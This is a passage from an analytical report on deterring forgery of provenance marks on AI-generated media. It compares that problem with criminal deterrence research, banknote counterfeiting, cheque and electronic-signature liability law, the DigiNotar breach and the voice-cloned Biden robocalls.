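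None of these studies observed people forging provenance marks, and most of them concern crimes that happen on a particular street. Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly as "sentinels", whose visible presence makes a would-be robber decide against it, and much less by solving the crime afterwards. He doubts that better investigation materially raises the risk of arrest. Someone forging a mark at a desk has no police nearby, so the kind of deterrence Nagin considers most effective is missing.

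In September 1944 the German army arrested the entire Danish police force. Street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, but fraud was less affected, according to an earlier account that Nagin cites. This suggests that the best evidence on the certainty of punishment, which comes from police presence, may not carry over to deception. But this was one episode under military occupation, and it doesn't show that fraudsters ignore the law. People may have held back from fraud because their victims knew who they were, or because they expected the courts to catch up with them later.

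The closest thing online to a sentinel is probably a check that happens before the deception succeeds, such as an insurer's software that examines every photograph sent with a claim. Such a check could deter people by making the attempt look pointless, even if nobody ever faced prosecution. In the formula, it would reduce B, because a forgery that the insurer rejects earns nothing.

*The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders* (Anker, Doleac and Landersø, 2021) provides better evidence on after-the-fact tracing, from a large expansion of Denmark's DNA database. Registration reduced reoffending within the following year by up to 42 per cent. It also made the police more likely to identify those who did reoffend. The researchers used this to estimate that a 1 per cent relative rise in the probability of detection (for example, from 10 to 10.1 per cent) reduces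 crime by more than 2 per cent.

The finding is encouraging for marks because a DNA profile, like an identifier in a watermark, doesn't physically prevent an offence but makes the offender easier to identify. But the Danish state already had each registered person's name and profile, and DNA left at a burglary is harder to remove than a mark that a screenshot can strip. The closest equivalent is a watermark tied to a verified customer account. Someone running an open-weight model at home is like a burglar who has never been in the database. The Danish estimate also should not be applied to a p of 0.1 per cent, because even a large relative increase from there would leave the forger almost certain to escape.

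Arnold Ventures' *Increasing the Certainty of Punishment*, a January 2026 briefing from an American philanthropy, reports that police often clear under 15 per cent of property crimes, and treats this as a serious failure of deterrence. Not every cleared case ends in punishment, so p is lower than the clearance rate. Even so, a burglar may be far more likely to be punished than a careful forger abroad.

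In other respects, online deceivers may be easier to deter than robbers. Forging a signature takes some planning, which gives a person time to consider the risk, whereas much street crime is impulsive. Many people who might misuse a mark also have jobs, reputations and money to lose, so a modest p could be enough to deter them, particularly if they stand to gain little.

The only estimate that bears directly on marks comes from an internal Microsoft analysis. Young and colleagues expected any single method to bring little benefit for some kinds of harm. The analysis covered 14 kinds of risk, including harassment, extortion, sexual images made without consent, disinformation and phishing, and counted both deterrence and help for platforms in blocking content. They thought combining methods might add to the benefits. Their brief account gives no figures, so it supports caution about deterrence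 but can't be used to set a value for p.

### What deterrence does for a reader's trust

Penalties also matter to people who will never meet a forger, because the number of forgeries in circulation determines how much a valid credential is worth. The calculation uses Bayes' rule. Let g be the share of all items that are genuine, a the share of genuine items that carry credentials, and f the share of fakes that carry forged ones. The chance that an item with a valid credential is genuine is then

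ga / (ga + (1 − g)f)

Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 pictures are genuine and 1,000 are fake. If 20 per cent of the genuine pictures carry credentials and 1 per cent of the fakes carry forged ones, 1,800 genuine pictures and 10 fakes have credentials. A reader who sees a valid credential can then be 99.4 per cent sure (1,800/1,810) that the picture is genuine. If the share of fakes with forged credentials rises to 10 per cent, 100 fakes have them and the figure falls to 94.7 per cent.

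The chance that the credential is misleading has risen from about one in 180 to one in 19. When 10 per cent of pictures are forged, a reader who trusted every picture would be right 90 per cent of the time, and the credential has lost half of what it could add to that.

The table varies the assumptions. All the inputs in it and in the rest of this section are invented, and they show only how the quantities depend on one another.

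| Genuine items | Genuine items with credentials | Fakes with forged credentials | Chance that an item with a valid credential is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 1% | 99.4% |
| 90% | 20% | 10% | 94.7% |
| 90% | 2% | 10% | 64.3% |
| 50% | 20% | 1% | 95.2% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 66.7% |

If only 2 per cent of genuine pictures carry credentials and more than 2 per cent of fakes carry forged ones, a picture with a credential is more likely to be fake than a picture chosen at random. A penalty that suppresses forgery is therefore most valuable while honest use is still rare. It is also very valuable when half the pictures are fake, as they might be in the first hours after an attack or a disaster. If, in that case, 20 per cent of genuine pictures carry credentials, reducing the share of fakes with forged credentials from 10 per cent to 1 per cent cuts the chance that a picture with a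 credential is fake from one in three to about one in 21.

However, deterrence will not remove forgeries evenly. The first people to give up are those for whom B only just exceeds c + pF, so the remaining forgeries will tend to be those whose makers have the most to gain. A credential could then be right 99.4 per cent of the time and still fail on a picture with a great deal of money or power at stake.

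Penalties are less helpful for judging content without a mark. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 items are AI-made, that 40 per cent of those keep their AI marks, and that no human-made item carries a false AI mark. Then 180 of the 880 unmarked items are AI-made. The absence of a mark lowers the probability that an item is AI-made only from 30 per cent to 20.5 per cent.

If a disclosure duty and a removal ban together doubled the survival rate to 80 per cent, the AI-made share of unmarked items would fall to 7.9 per cent. This would be a great improvement for a reader who wants to know how much of what he sees is synthetic, and he would have better grounds for thinking an unmarked picture was not AI-made. But suppose that 10 of the 300 AI items are meant to deceive, and that their makers strip the marks or use a generator that never adds them. All 10 would be unmarked at either survival rate. The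 chance that an unmarked item was meant to deceive him would then rise slightly, from 1.1 to 1.3 per cent, because more of the honest AI items would keep their marks.

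## What keeps counterfeit banknotes rare?

Between 1797 and 1821, Britain relied on extreme penalties to protect banknotes that were easy to copy. During a war with France, people withdrew gold from the Bank of England so quickly that the government stopped the Bank from paying out any more. To keep money circulating, the Bank issued £1 and £2 notes for the first time. It printed them hastily and badly, and many recipients had never used paper money. Crosby reports in *The Bank Restriction Act (1797) and Banknote Forgery* (2013) that the Bank's own engraver told a court he could identify some forged £2 notes only by a single mark that changed every month.

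Charles Dickens's magazine *Household Words* later reported that Bank staff had stamped 131,331 notes as forged between January 1812 and April 1818, more than 107,000 of them £1 notes. The article, which Dickens Journals Online reproduces, also describes a man near Portsmouth who complained in 1818 that the Bank had stamped a genuine note as forged, and the Bank agreed after checking the note again.

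Forging a Bank of England note had been punishable by death since 1697, and passing a forged one, known as "uttering", since 1725. According to the London Record Society's *Prisoners' Letters to the Bank of England, 1781-1827* (2007), the Bank prosecuted more than 2,000 people over forged notes during the period and just after it. Most were poor people who had passed notes, because the forgers were much harder to catch. In 1801, Parliament created a lesser offence, drafted by the Bank's solicitors, of knowingly possessing forged notes or possessing equipment for making banknote paper. The punishment was 14 years' transportation to Australia. The Bank then offered to drop the capital charge against most defendants if they pleaded guilty to possession.

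Between 1804 and 1834, forged-note trials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, led to 565 sentences of transportation and 126 death sentences, 58 of which were carried out. The number of executions nationwide is uncertain. The Bank of England's *Freshfields Prison Correspondence 1781-1840* puts it at over 300, but McGowen (2007), in *Managing the Gallows*, found that the Bank chose not to record who was executed. The figure of over 300 may count death sentences rather than executions, and many death sentences ended in a reprieve.

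The threat was real, but it didn't stop the forgeries. Prosecutions reached a twenty-year high of 142 in 1817. The Bank may have prevented something worse, but it did little to improve the notes. It considered about 180 proposals for a note that nobody could imitate, and one of its own printers copied the most promising with two plates and a hinge. McGowen notes that a few early improvements did reduce forgery for a while, so *Household Words* went too far in arguing that elaborate designs were useless because a crude imitation would fool an untrained eye.

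The problem ended when the Bank returned to gold in 1821 and withdrew the small notes. Crosby attributes the change to inflation and the national debt, not to public anger over the hangings. In the next nine years, by the magazine's count on Dickens Journals Online, there were eight executions and fewer than 100 convictions. The fall in convictions exaggerates the improvement somewhat, because the Bank also stopped prosecuting people for possession. But when Parliament later abolished the death penalty for these offences, forgery rose only slightly and temporarily. Withdrawing the small notes seems to have reduced forgery much more than the death penalty had.

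### The modern defences

Counterfeits are now very rare in most rich countries. The European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 14 counterfeits per million genuine notes, or about one in 71,000. Banks and police withdrew 444,000 fakes in 2025. The rate was 18 per million in 2024, according to Eunews' *False euros on the rise* (2025). These figures exclude undetected fakes.

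People can check a euro note without equipment, using a method the central banks call "feel, look and tilt". The paper feels distinctive and contains a watermark, and on newer notes an emerald number changes colour as the note moves. Most counterfeiters imitate these features poorly or leave them out. The Bundesbank's *Fewer counterfeits in circulation*, which covers the first half of 2026, reports that people in Germany are still passing notes printed with the words "movie money" or "prop copy". These notes are accepted only when the recipient doesn't inspect them. Central banks also test the cash-sorting machines that shops and banks use, and these machines catch many of the fakes that people miss.

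No design lasts indefinitely. Canada added a patch of colour-shifting foil to its notes in 1986 to defeat colour copiers, and it worked for about a decade before counterfeiters learned to imitate it. Central banks therefore replace whole series of notes, in the United States every seven to ten years. The old notes remain a weakness for as long as shops accept them. Between 2014 and 2016, police in Quebec identified a ring that was copying C$100 notes from two superseded series, as the RCMP's *Combatting counterfeit currency* describes. (The RCMP, or Royal Canadian Mounted Police, is Canada's national police force.)

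Criminal law covers more than spending counterfeit notes. According to an RCMP fact sheet, creating, using or possessing counterfeit currency in Canada can bring up to 14 years in prison. A possession offence lets the police act before the notes reach a shop, and prosecutors don't have to prove who printed them. Britain's 1801 law applied the same idea to papermaking equipment. When police arrested a couple in Winnipeg in 2006, they found C$16,000 in good-quality fake notes and enough foil ribbon to make another C$70,000.

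Through the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, central banks have also developed technology that recognises protected banknote designs, and manufacturers voluntarily build it into scanners, printers and image-editing programs. A program that detects a note will not open or print the image. This discourages casual counterfeiters, such as an office worker trying to copy a $20 bill, without anyone having to catch them. It hasn't stopped people who are prepared to work around it. In 2007, after the Bank of Canada had adopted several of the group's technologies, inkjet printers still produced the vast majority of Canadian counterfeits.

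### Why the holder bears the loss

Central banks do not compensate people who accept a counterfeit note. Anyone who discovers one must give it up, and knowingly spending it is a crime. Credit card companies, by contrast, usually cover their customers' losses from fraud.

The rule against reimbursing people for counterfeits is hard on a shopkeeper who has done nothing wrong, but it gives the person best placed to inspect a note a reason to do so. If the central bank bought back every fake at face value, a shopkeeper would have no financial reason to refuse one, and a counterfeiter could sell his fakes to the bank through innocent customers. The Bundesbank tells the public to check notes because it won't replace counterfeits.

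When fakes become common, the incentive may also lead people to protect themselves by refusing genuine notes. Canada had this problem in the early 2000s.

### Canada's surge and decline

Counterfeiting of Canadian notes wasn't a significant problem before 1992. In the 1970s and 1980s, criminals in Canada preferred to copy American notes, which used a single colour. Colour copiers, and later cheap scanners and inkjet printers, removed the protection that multiple colours had given Canadian notes. The RCMP's *Counterfeit Currency in Canada* (2007) describes how Wesley Weber produced fake C$100 notes that began to appear in Toronto in June 2000. Almost 15 per cent of retailers between Windsor and Montreal put up signs refusing notes. By September 2007, nearly C$7.7 million of his counterfeits had entered circulation.

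The Bank of Canada made counterfeiting worse in 2001 by issuing new C$5 and C$10 notes with very few security features. Counterfeiters quickly began copying them. Roughly 100,000 fakes circulated each year from 1998 to 2002. In 2004, people found 552,700, or 470 per million genuine notes.

That same year the Bank began issuing notes with a holographic stripe, a security thread and a number that becomes complete when held up to the light. The rate fell to 326 per million in 2005, 221 in 2006 and 133 by July 2007. By 2021, after the country had moved to polymer notes, it was 7 per million, according to Blue Line's *Counterfeit currency*. Central Banking's *Counterfeiting rate 'extremely low' for Canadian polymer notes* reported 0.56 fakes per million polymer notes when three-quarters of the notes in circulation were polymer.

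At the same time, a police team from the Peel region, near Toronto, closed operations linked to more than half of the fake C$20 and C$50 notes that the RCMP's counterfeit bureau received in 2005 and 2006, according to the Bank of Canada's *Anti-Counterfeiting Connections* (2007). The government then gave the RCMP C$9 million over two years, which paid for specialist teams in Toronto, Montreal and Vancouver. In its *Annual Report 2006*, the Bank of Canada credited the fall in counterfeiting mainly to the new notes and the police, but also mentioned stricter courts and better checking by retailers. The RCMP added that criminals' move into credit and debit card fraud was another possible cause.

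### A model of counterfeiters and checkers

*The Economics of Counterfeiting* (Quercioli and Smith, 2015) presents a mathematical model of how these influences affect one another. In the model, counterfeiters decide whether to enter the business and how good a fake to make, while everyone else decides how carefully to look at the notes they receive.

New counterfeiters keep entering for as long as the business is profitable, so in the long run it only just breaks even:

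s × N × D = C + L

Suppose a counterfeiter prints N = 1,000 fake notes of face value D = $20. The production cost, which rises with quality, is C = $2,000, and the expected legal penalty is L = $8,000. He breaks even if s, the share of notes that get past both the police and the first person to receive them, is one half. If the expected penalty rises to $13,000 and the production cost stays the same, he needs three-quarters of them to pass.

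When the penalty rises, some counterfeiters can no longer break even and give up, so fakes become scarcer. People then have less reason to check, and they check less until the remaining counterfeiters break even again. As a result, each remaining fake is more likely to fool somebody. In an earlier version of the paper, *Counterfeit $$$*, Quercioli and Smith warned that police work can displace the public's checking in the same way. Easier checking also reduces the number of fakes, but it makes people more likely to spot a fake while spending less effort looking.

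The amount of checking depends on what a person expects to lose:

expected loss = k × (1 − v) × d × D

Someone who receives a counterfeit note loses money only if he fails to notice it and the next person or bank catches it when he spends it. If one note in 10,000 is fake, and he and the next recipient each have an even chance of spotting it, a $20 note exposes him to an average loss of one-twentieth of a cent, which justifies only a glance. His expected loss is higher when others check carefully, because a fake costs him nothing if he unknowingly passes it on. Quercioli and Smith call this a "hot potato" game.

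They compared the model with records of more than eight million fake notes that Americans found in circulation between 1995 and 2004, and over five million that the authorities seized before they circulated, along with some older and later data. Counterfeiters rarely copy $1 notes. About 2 per million were fakes found in circulation each year, compared with 72 per million for the $20. Higher-value fakes were better made. The €500 note, which people have the most reason to inspect, had less than a tenth of the €200 note's counterfeiting rate.

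The most revealing evidence comes from worn or surplus notes that commercial banks send to the Federal Reserve, America's central bank. Any fakes among them have gone unnoticed by everyone who handled them. Among denominations up to $50, low-value fakes were more likely than high-value ones to reach the Federal Reserve, even though they are the crudest and should be the easiest to catch. People had evidently not thought them worth examining.

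From 1970 to 1985, the authorities seized about 90 per cent of known American counterfeits before they circulated, but from 2000 to 2007 the share was only about 20 per cent. Quercioli and Smith attribute the change to cheap digital printing. One likely reason it had this effect is that thousands of small producers with home printers are harder to find than a few with printing presses.

The data support the model's account of checking and production costs. None of these comparisons involves a change in the penalty, so they do not test the model's deduction that tougher penalties reduce counterfeiting.

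### How much is due to the law?

An earlier episode in Canada comes closest to separating the effect of better notes from that of better enforcement. The country introduced multicoloured notes one denomination at a time, starting with the C$20 in June 1970 and finishing with the C$100 in May 1976. Quercioli and Smith report that the rate of fakes found in circulation fell by 99 per cent for the three lowest denominations, 98 per cent for the C$50 and 93 per cent for the C$100. For every denomination, the rate peaked in the year the new note was introduced or the year after.

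A harsher law or a police campaign would probably have affected all five notes at about the same time, so the staggered declines are strong evidence that the new designs caused them. Some counterfeiters may have switched to the denominations that had not yet changed, which would make the early successes look larger than they were. The colours were easy for shopkeepers to recognise and expensive for counterfeiters to print, but the protection was temporary, as the surge 30 years later showed.

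The causes of the decline after 2004 are much harder to separate. The RCMP's specialist teams can't have started it, because the government didn't create them until 2006, but other police forces were already breaking up large operations. The new notes probably made that work more effective. According to the RCMP, the striped notes stopped hobbyists and left only well-organised groups with the equipment and patience to copy them. When a few groups produce most of the fakes, shutting one down noticeably reduces the supply.

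The police seem to have kept counterfeits rare more by stopping counterfeiters than by deterring them. A 16-member Manitoba ring set up again in a new place each time its leaders got bail. After police arrested the ringleader in 2005, the ring's notes disappeared from Winnipeg, although smaller producers later became a growing problem there. A Vancouver counterfeiter who pleaded guilty said he intended to start again when he left prison. Such cases can't show how many people the law deterred from ever starting, and those people may well outnumber the ones who were caught.

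Banknotes suggest that the law adds little when almost anyone can make a convincing copy and more when hard-to-copy notes have reduced the number of people who can, but they don't support a precise estimate. The US Secret Service estimates that about 99 per cent of its counterfeiting arrests end in conviction, and Quercioli and Smith assume in their model that counterfeiters are always caught eventually. Both are far from the one-in-a-thousand chance of punishment in the earlier online insurance fraud example.

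### From banknotes to media

A central bank is the only issuer of its currency, so it can put security features on every note and teach the public a single set of checks. A shopkeeper can safely refuse a note that lacks those features. Many companies sign media, and most genuine photographs carry no signature at all, so a viewer can't safely reject a photograph for lacking one. A central bank can also replace a design that counterfeiters have mastered. C2PA can revise its standard, but it can't recall the cameras and phones people already own, and these may remain a weak point, as old banknotes do.

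Counterfeit money is also a physical object, and each fake note can deceive only one recipient at a time. The counterfeiter has to print every note and get somebody to accept it, and he risks discovery at each attempt. Quercioli and Smith limit the number of notes in their model for this reason. Someone who forges a camera signature does the work once, and other people can then copy the picture a million times without further work from him. A bank that finds a fake note removes it from circulation for good, but exposing a fake picture leaves all its copies in circulation.

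Possession offences would be harder to justify for media. A person with a stack of fake $20 notes rarely has an innocent explanation, but people use image editors and AI generators mostly for lawful purposes. Copying controls transfer somewhat better, since a company can build marking into its image generator much as a printer maker builds in a check for banknotes. But the banknote check only has to recognise a limited set of official designs, and users can't easily rewrite the device's software, whereas someone running an open-weight model can switch the marking off.

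The largest difference between counterfeit banknotes and fake media is who loses money. A person who shares a fake video usually loses nothing and may gain attention, so he has less reason to inspect it than a shopkeeper has to inspect a $1 note. Better checking tools will not change that by themselves. Insurers that pay claims based on photographs, and newspapers that risk their reputations by publishing them, already have a reason to check provenance marks. For other recipients, the law would have to create that reason by making someone who can check bear the loss, as it does with banks that pay forged cheques.

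## Why do signatures work when anyone can forge one?

A handwritten signature has less technical protection than a banknote. Most people can copy one passably after a little practice, and the recipient usually has nothing to compare it with. Courts have also accepted initials, rubber stamps and, from people who couldn't write, a cross in place of a name. People still sign mortgages by hand because the law has never relied only on the signature itself.

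Signatures work partly because the law punishes forgery. In England, making a false document to deceive someone to their detriment can bring up to ten years in prison under the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981. The law also requires witnesses for some documents, particularly wills, whose signers will be dead by the time anyone disputes them. Under the Wills Act 1837, two witnesses must be present together when the person signs or acknowledges the signature, and a witness who stands to inherit loses the gift. A forger therefore needs either two accomplices, each of whom could later expose him, or two more forged signatures.

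Most contracts have no witnesses. If a woman denies signing a loan agreement, the court looks at what happened before and after the alleged signing, such as what the emails said, where the money went, and whether she made the first repayments. This evidence is much harder to fake than a signature, and most of it accumulates without anyone intending it as proof.

When a forger has disappeared or spent the money, someone else has to bear the loss. Signature law has rules for deciding who, and the rules for cheques are the most developed.

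### Who pays for a forged cheque?

In 1762 the Court of King's Bench in London had to decide which of two men cheated by the same forger should bear the loss. John Price had agreed to pay bills of exchange that Benjamin Sutton drew on him. (A bill of exchange is a written order to pay, and a cheque is one addressed to a bank.) Pfotenhauer recounts in *Price v. Neal* that Edward Neal acquired two such bills after several other people had endorsed them. Price paid the first, then accepted the second in writing and paid it too. A man named Lee had forged Sutton's signature on both. The authorities hanged Lee, but Price had still lost £80, so he sued Neal for it.

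Neal's lawyer argued that Price had been negligent because he should have satisfied himself that Sutton had really drawn the bills, according to the argument quoted in Woodward's *The Law Of Quasi Contracts*. Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, let Neal keep the money because it was Price's business to know Sutton's handwriting and Neal had paid for the bills in good faith. Mansfield added that even if Price had not been negligent, he saw no reason to move the loss from one innocent man to another. *Price v. Neal Under the N. I. L* (1930) states the resulting rule that someone who pays a bill drawn on him cannot recover the money just because the drawer's signature turns out to be forged.

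The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that American states have enacted with variations, keeps this rule for cheques. Suppose a thief takes a blank cheque from Ana's company, forges her signature on it for $3,000 and pays it into an account at another bank. Ana's bank pays the cheque, but it normally has to refund her because she never ordered the payment. It can't recover the money from the other bank if that bank acted in good faith. If the thief had instead intercepted a cheque that Ana had signed and forged her supplier's endorsement on the back, the loss would usually pass to the bank that took the deposit, because that bank dealt with the person pretending to be the supplier. In both cases the loss falls on the bank with the better chance of catching the forgery.

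Ana's own carelessness can change this. Under section 3-406, as printed in Nebraska Legislature's *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 3-406*, a person whose lack of ordinary care substantially contributes to a forgery cannot rely on the forgery against someone who paid in good faith. The code's official commentary gives the example of an employer who keeps a rubber signature stamp and blank cheques in an unlocked drawer. If the bank was careless too, the court divides the loss. If it held Ana 70 per cent responsible, she would bear $2,100 and the bank $900. New York's older version, reproduced in New York State Senate's *Negligence Contributing to Alteration or Unauthorized Signature*, does not divide the loss. A careless customer there bears all of it as long as the bank followed reasonable commercial standards.

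Section 4-406 covers forgeries that a customer could have noticed afterwards. According to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Customer's Duty to Discover and Report Unauthorized Signature or Alteration*, the bank has to provide a statement that identifies each cheque, and the number, amount and date of payment are enough to do this. The customer then has to check the statement promptly.

Suppose Ana's bookkeeper forges a $1,000 cheque in the middle of each month from January to May. The January statement arrives on 1 February, but Ana reports nothing until 10 June. She had a reasonable time, at most 30 days, to spot the first forgery and so prevent later ones. The bank will normally bear the loss on the January and February cheques, and Ana will bear the loss on the other three, which is $3,000 of the $5,000. If the bank was careless, it would again have to share Ana's loss.

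According to the text published by the Hawaii State Legislature, a bank customer can't complain about a forged signature after a year, no matter how careless the bank was. The bank's contract can shorten this period, for example to 30 days (LexisNexis, 2018).

The code doesn't require a bank that processes cheques by machine to look at each signature, as long as skipping this fits the bank's own procedures and general banking practice. So quite possibly nobody checks Ana's signature. The bank accepts the losses from some forgeries, and Ana catches others when she reads her statement.

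British law also makes the bank bear the loss by default. Pinsent Masons' *Identity theft and credit card fraud* explains that, under the Bills of Exchange Act 1882, a bank that debits a customer for a cheque with a forged signature must re-credit the account, and that the bank must prove a disputed signature is genuine.

Little cheque fraud now succeeds in Britain. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counted 795 cases in 2025, with losses of £4.1 million, both the lowest on record. Forged signatures accounted for 364 of the cases and £1.7 million of the losses, somewhat more than the year before. Banks stopped a further £107.4 million, or 96 per cent of all attempted cheque fraud by value.

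Cheque fraud remains a serious problem in the United States. Banks and other firms filed 475,878 reports of suspicious activity involving cheques in 2025, 8.7 per cent fewer than in 2024, according to Witchey (2026), in *What 2025 SAR Data Reveals About Fraud Across Payment Systems*. In a survey of about 400 institutions, Federal Reserve Financial Services' *2026 Risk Officer Report* (2026) found that 63 per cent had seen attempted cheque fraud and 31 per cent had lost money to it. In a survey described in Georgia CEO's *Over 75% of US Firms Experienced Payments Fraud in 2025* (2026), 58 per cent of American organisations reported that fraudsters had targeted their cheques, more than for any other payment method.

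These figures aren't directly comparable, since a suspicious activity report isn't a confirmed loss. But banks bear the loss by default in both countries, so that rule can't explain the difference. It's more probably because Americans still post a lot of cheques, which thieves steal and alter.

Risk officers in the Federal Reserve survey named Positive Pay as one remedy. A company sends its bank a list of the cheques it has issued, and the bank stops any cheque that isn't on the list. This catches a forged cheque even if the signature is perfect, because the comparison doesn't depend on the signature.

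### Electronic signatures in America and Europe

The US Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000, or ESIGN, gives electronic signatures about as little technical protection as handwritten ones. Typing a name or clicking a button can count as a signature if the person meant to sign. A court can't reject a contract solely because the signature is electronic, and states can't require one particular technology. The act excludes wills and some important notices, such as those for eviction.

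ESIGN creates no presumption that the person named made the click. A company that wants to enforce the contract has to show that they did, usually with login records, a code sent to the customer's phone or evidence that the customer went on to use the service. Courts treat the question much as they would for an ink signature.

The European Union's eIDAS regulation, which has applied since 2016, also forbids courts to reject a signature merely because it is electronic. But it gives greater legal effect to signatures made with stronger technology. An "advanced" signature must identify the signer, reveal later changes to the document and use a key that, with a high level of confidence, only the signer can control. A "qualified" signature must also be made with an approved device and backed by a certificate from a provider supervised by a national authority. It has the same legal effect as a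 handwritten signature, and every member state must recognise it.

Companies can use an electronic seal, which is an organisation's equivalent of a personal signature. If the seal is qualified, courts presume that the data are intact and came from that organisation. They similarly presume that the date on a qualified timestamp is correct. Content Credentials resemble seals more than personal signatures, since a company's product usually signs them. However, an issuer's place on C2PA's trust list does not make its certificates qualified.

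Under eIDAS, the firms that issue certificates and timestamps are liable for damage they cause intentionally or negligently by breaching their duties. Someone who sues an ordinary provider has to prove fault, while a qualified provider is presumed to be at fault unless it proves otherwise. This difference matters because outsiders can rarely see how a company guarded its keys. A provider can limit its liability by announcing restrictions on how people may use its service, if third parties can recognise those restrictions.

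### DigiNotar

All of this depends on the certificate issuers, and in 2011 one of them, the Dutch company DigiNotar, failed. It issued certificates for websites, including the Dutch government's, and qualified certificates for personal signatures. In June an intruder entered its network and issued at least 531 false certificates in its name. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but did not make it public. It revoked the false certificates it could find but missed one for Google's websites.

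In August, somebody used that certificate to impersonate Google to internet users in Iran, which made it possible to read their email. Traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses was exposed. Browsers accepted the certificate because an issuer on their trust lists had signed it, so the cryptography had worked correctly. The deception was discovered only because Google's Chrome browser carried a separate list of the keys that Google's sites should use. An Iranian user saw the resulting warning and asked about it on a help forum.

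Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their trust lists within days. This also invalidated the certificates of its honest customers, and the Dutch government had to take over the company's operations while it replaced certificates across public services. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands to allow time for the replacements. DigiNotar went bankrupt about three weeks after the news broke. Investigators from the security firm Fox-IT found weak passwords and out-of-date software at DigiNotar, which had passed its audits.

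An EU directive of 1999 had already made issuers of qualified certificates liable for negligence and put the burden of proof on them. It didn't cover website certificates like the false one for Google. It should still have given DigiNotar a reason to protect its network, but evidently that wasn't enough. DigiNotar also went bankrupt, so it couldn't have compensated anybody in Iran. The eIDAS regulation extended liability to more services and requires qualified providers to hold insurance or sufficient funds, undergo an audit at least every two years and report serious breaches within 24 hours.

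Removal from the trust lists was the penalty that mattered. It was quick and ended the business, but it depended on a few browser makers being able to enforce it on nearly everyone's computer. The makers of C2PA checking tools have not yet shown that they can enforce a removal this widely, as the case of Nikon's revoked certificate makes clear.

### Who pays for a stolen key?

When a thief uses someone's signing key, the provider's liability doesn't help the key's owner. Bohm, Brown and Gladman objected in *Electronic Commerce* (2000) that the move to electronic instructions was letting banks escape the old rules on cheques. Under those rules, a bank had to prove that a disputed handwritten instruction was genuine, but some banks were adopting terms for telephone and online banking that could make customers liable for transactions they hadn't made.

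*Who Carries the Risk of Fraud in Online and Internet Banking?*, a supplement from the Foundation for Information Policy Research, describes online banking terms that generally made customers liable for every fraudulent transaction that took place before they noticed a problem. Some terms released customers who could prove the fraud, but the worst held them liable even then.

Legal presumptions can have the same effect as such contracts. In Germany, a valid qualified signature on a document is good evidence that the named person issued it, and anyone who denies this must present facts that raise serious doubt. That seems fair if the owner lent a friend the secure device that holds the key, but much less fair if malicious software used the key without the owner's knowledge. A victim of ordinary forgery can point to flaws in the handwriting or call a handwriting expert, but a stolen key produces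 exactly the signature the owner would have produced, so the victim may have nothing to show the court.

It also weakens the incentive to improve security. A bank has less reason to buy better detection if it can pass the losses from forgeries to its customers, who can't redesign the system. The problem may spread, because a 2024 amendment to eIDAS requires member states to offer their citizens digital wallets with free qualified signatures for private use.

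The same would happen with media if courts began to presume that signed pictures were genuine. If a forged but correctly signed photograph showed someone at a riot, that person would have to disprove it. After David Buchanan's attack on Google's Pixel phones, that could mean explaining a security flaw in a stranger's phone.

### Carriers that vouch for their callers

American telephone companies already work under a system that resembles Content Credentials and is backed by legal penalties. For years, callers could make any number appear on the recipient's screen, a practice called spoofing. Since 2021, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has required a growing range of carriers to sign calls under a framework called STIR/SHAKEN.

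The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes how carriers sign phone calls. The carrier that puts a call onto the network creates a short record containing its own name, the calling number and a grade called an attestation. It signs the record and sends it with the call. The receiving carrier checks the signature and can use the result to help decide whether to block the call or label it as likely spam. The record can't travel over older telephone equipment that doesn't use internet technology, so some calls lose it on the way, much as pictures lose their manifests on social media.

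An A attestation means the carrier originated the call, can identify the customer and has verified the customer's association with the number. A B means the carrier knows the customer but hasn't verified the number. A C is for calls the carrier knows less about, typically those it has brought in from abroad. None of the grades covers what the caller says, so a fraudster who calls from his own number can properly receive an A.

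To sign calls, a carrier needs permission from an industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority, and a certificate from one of 11 approved issuers. Carriers may pay another company to do the technical work. But rules published by the FCC (2025) require the carrier itself to choose the attestation and to sign with its own certificate, so a false attestation carries the name of the company responsible for it.

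### The fake Biden calls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It urged them to save their vote for November. The caller ID showed the number of a well-known local political operative who had nothing to do with the call.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged the calls. The campaign of Dean Phillips, one of Biden's opponents, was paying him at the time, according to CyberScoop. He admitted to writing the script, paying an acquaintance to clone the voice, choosing the number and directing a company to send the calls, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. That company, Life Corporation of Texas, used the carrier Lingo Telecom. Lingo told the FCC that it transmitted 3,978 of the calls, while officials put the total at about 9,581.

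Lingo signed its calls with an A grade. *Lingo Telecom Enters Consent Decree Over Use of AI*, from the law firm Baker Botts, reports that Lingo had not independently checked whether Life Corporation's customers had any right to the number. Lingo relied on what the FCC later described as a general promise that the customer would use only numbers associated with itself. The false grade made other carriers less likely to recognise the calls as spoofed.

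The authorities had publicly identified Life Corporation and Lingo by 6 February, just over two weeks after the calls. In May the FCC (2024) proposed to fine Lingo $2 million for breaking its caller authentication rules, and called the action the first of its kind. Lingo settled in August for $1 million, WBUR (2024) reported. The company also agreed to give an A only when it had supplied the caller's number itself, and to check its customers' identities.

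Lingo's $1 million penalty works out to about $251 for each of the 3,978 calls. Nobody has published what Lingo earned from them, but even at a generous cent each, they would have brought in only about $40. A carrier that expected to be caught once in every thousand such cases would face an average penalty of $1,000 per case, so it would still have had good reason to refuse the job. It is harder to compare the penalty with the cost of checking every customer, which Lingo avoided by accepting a promise.

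In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million, reasoning that he had initiated the calls even though others placed them. The FCC can't collect an unpaid fine itself, so it relies on the Justice Department to sue for it. New Hampshire also charged him with 26 criminal counts, according to RCR Wireless' *Settlement includes “historic” compliance plan, FCC says* (2024). Of the 22 counts that went to trial, half were felony charges of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and the rest were for impersonating a candidate.

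At the trial in June 2025, Kramer testified that he had wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI in politics. His lawyers argued that the voter suppression law didn't apply because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned the primary, so it was only a straw poll. They also pointed out that the recording never gave Biden's name and that Biden had not entered the primary. The jury acquitted Kramer on every count.

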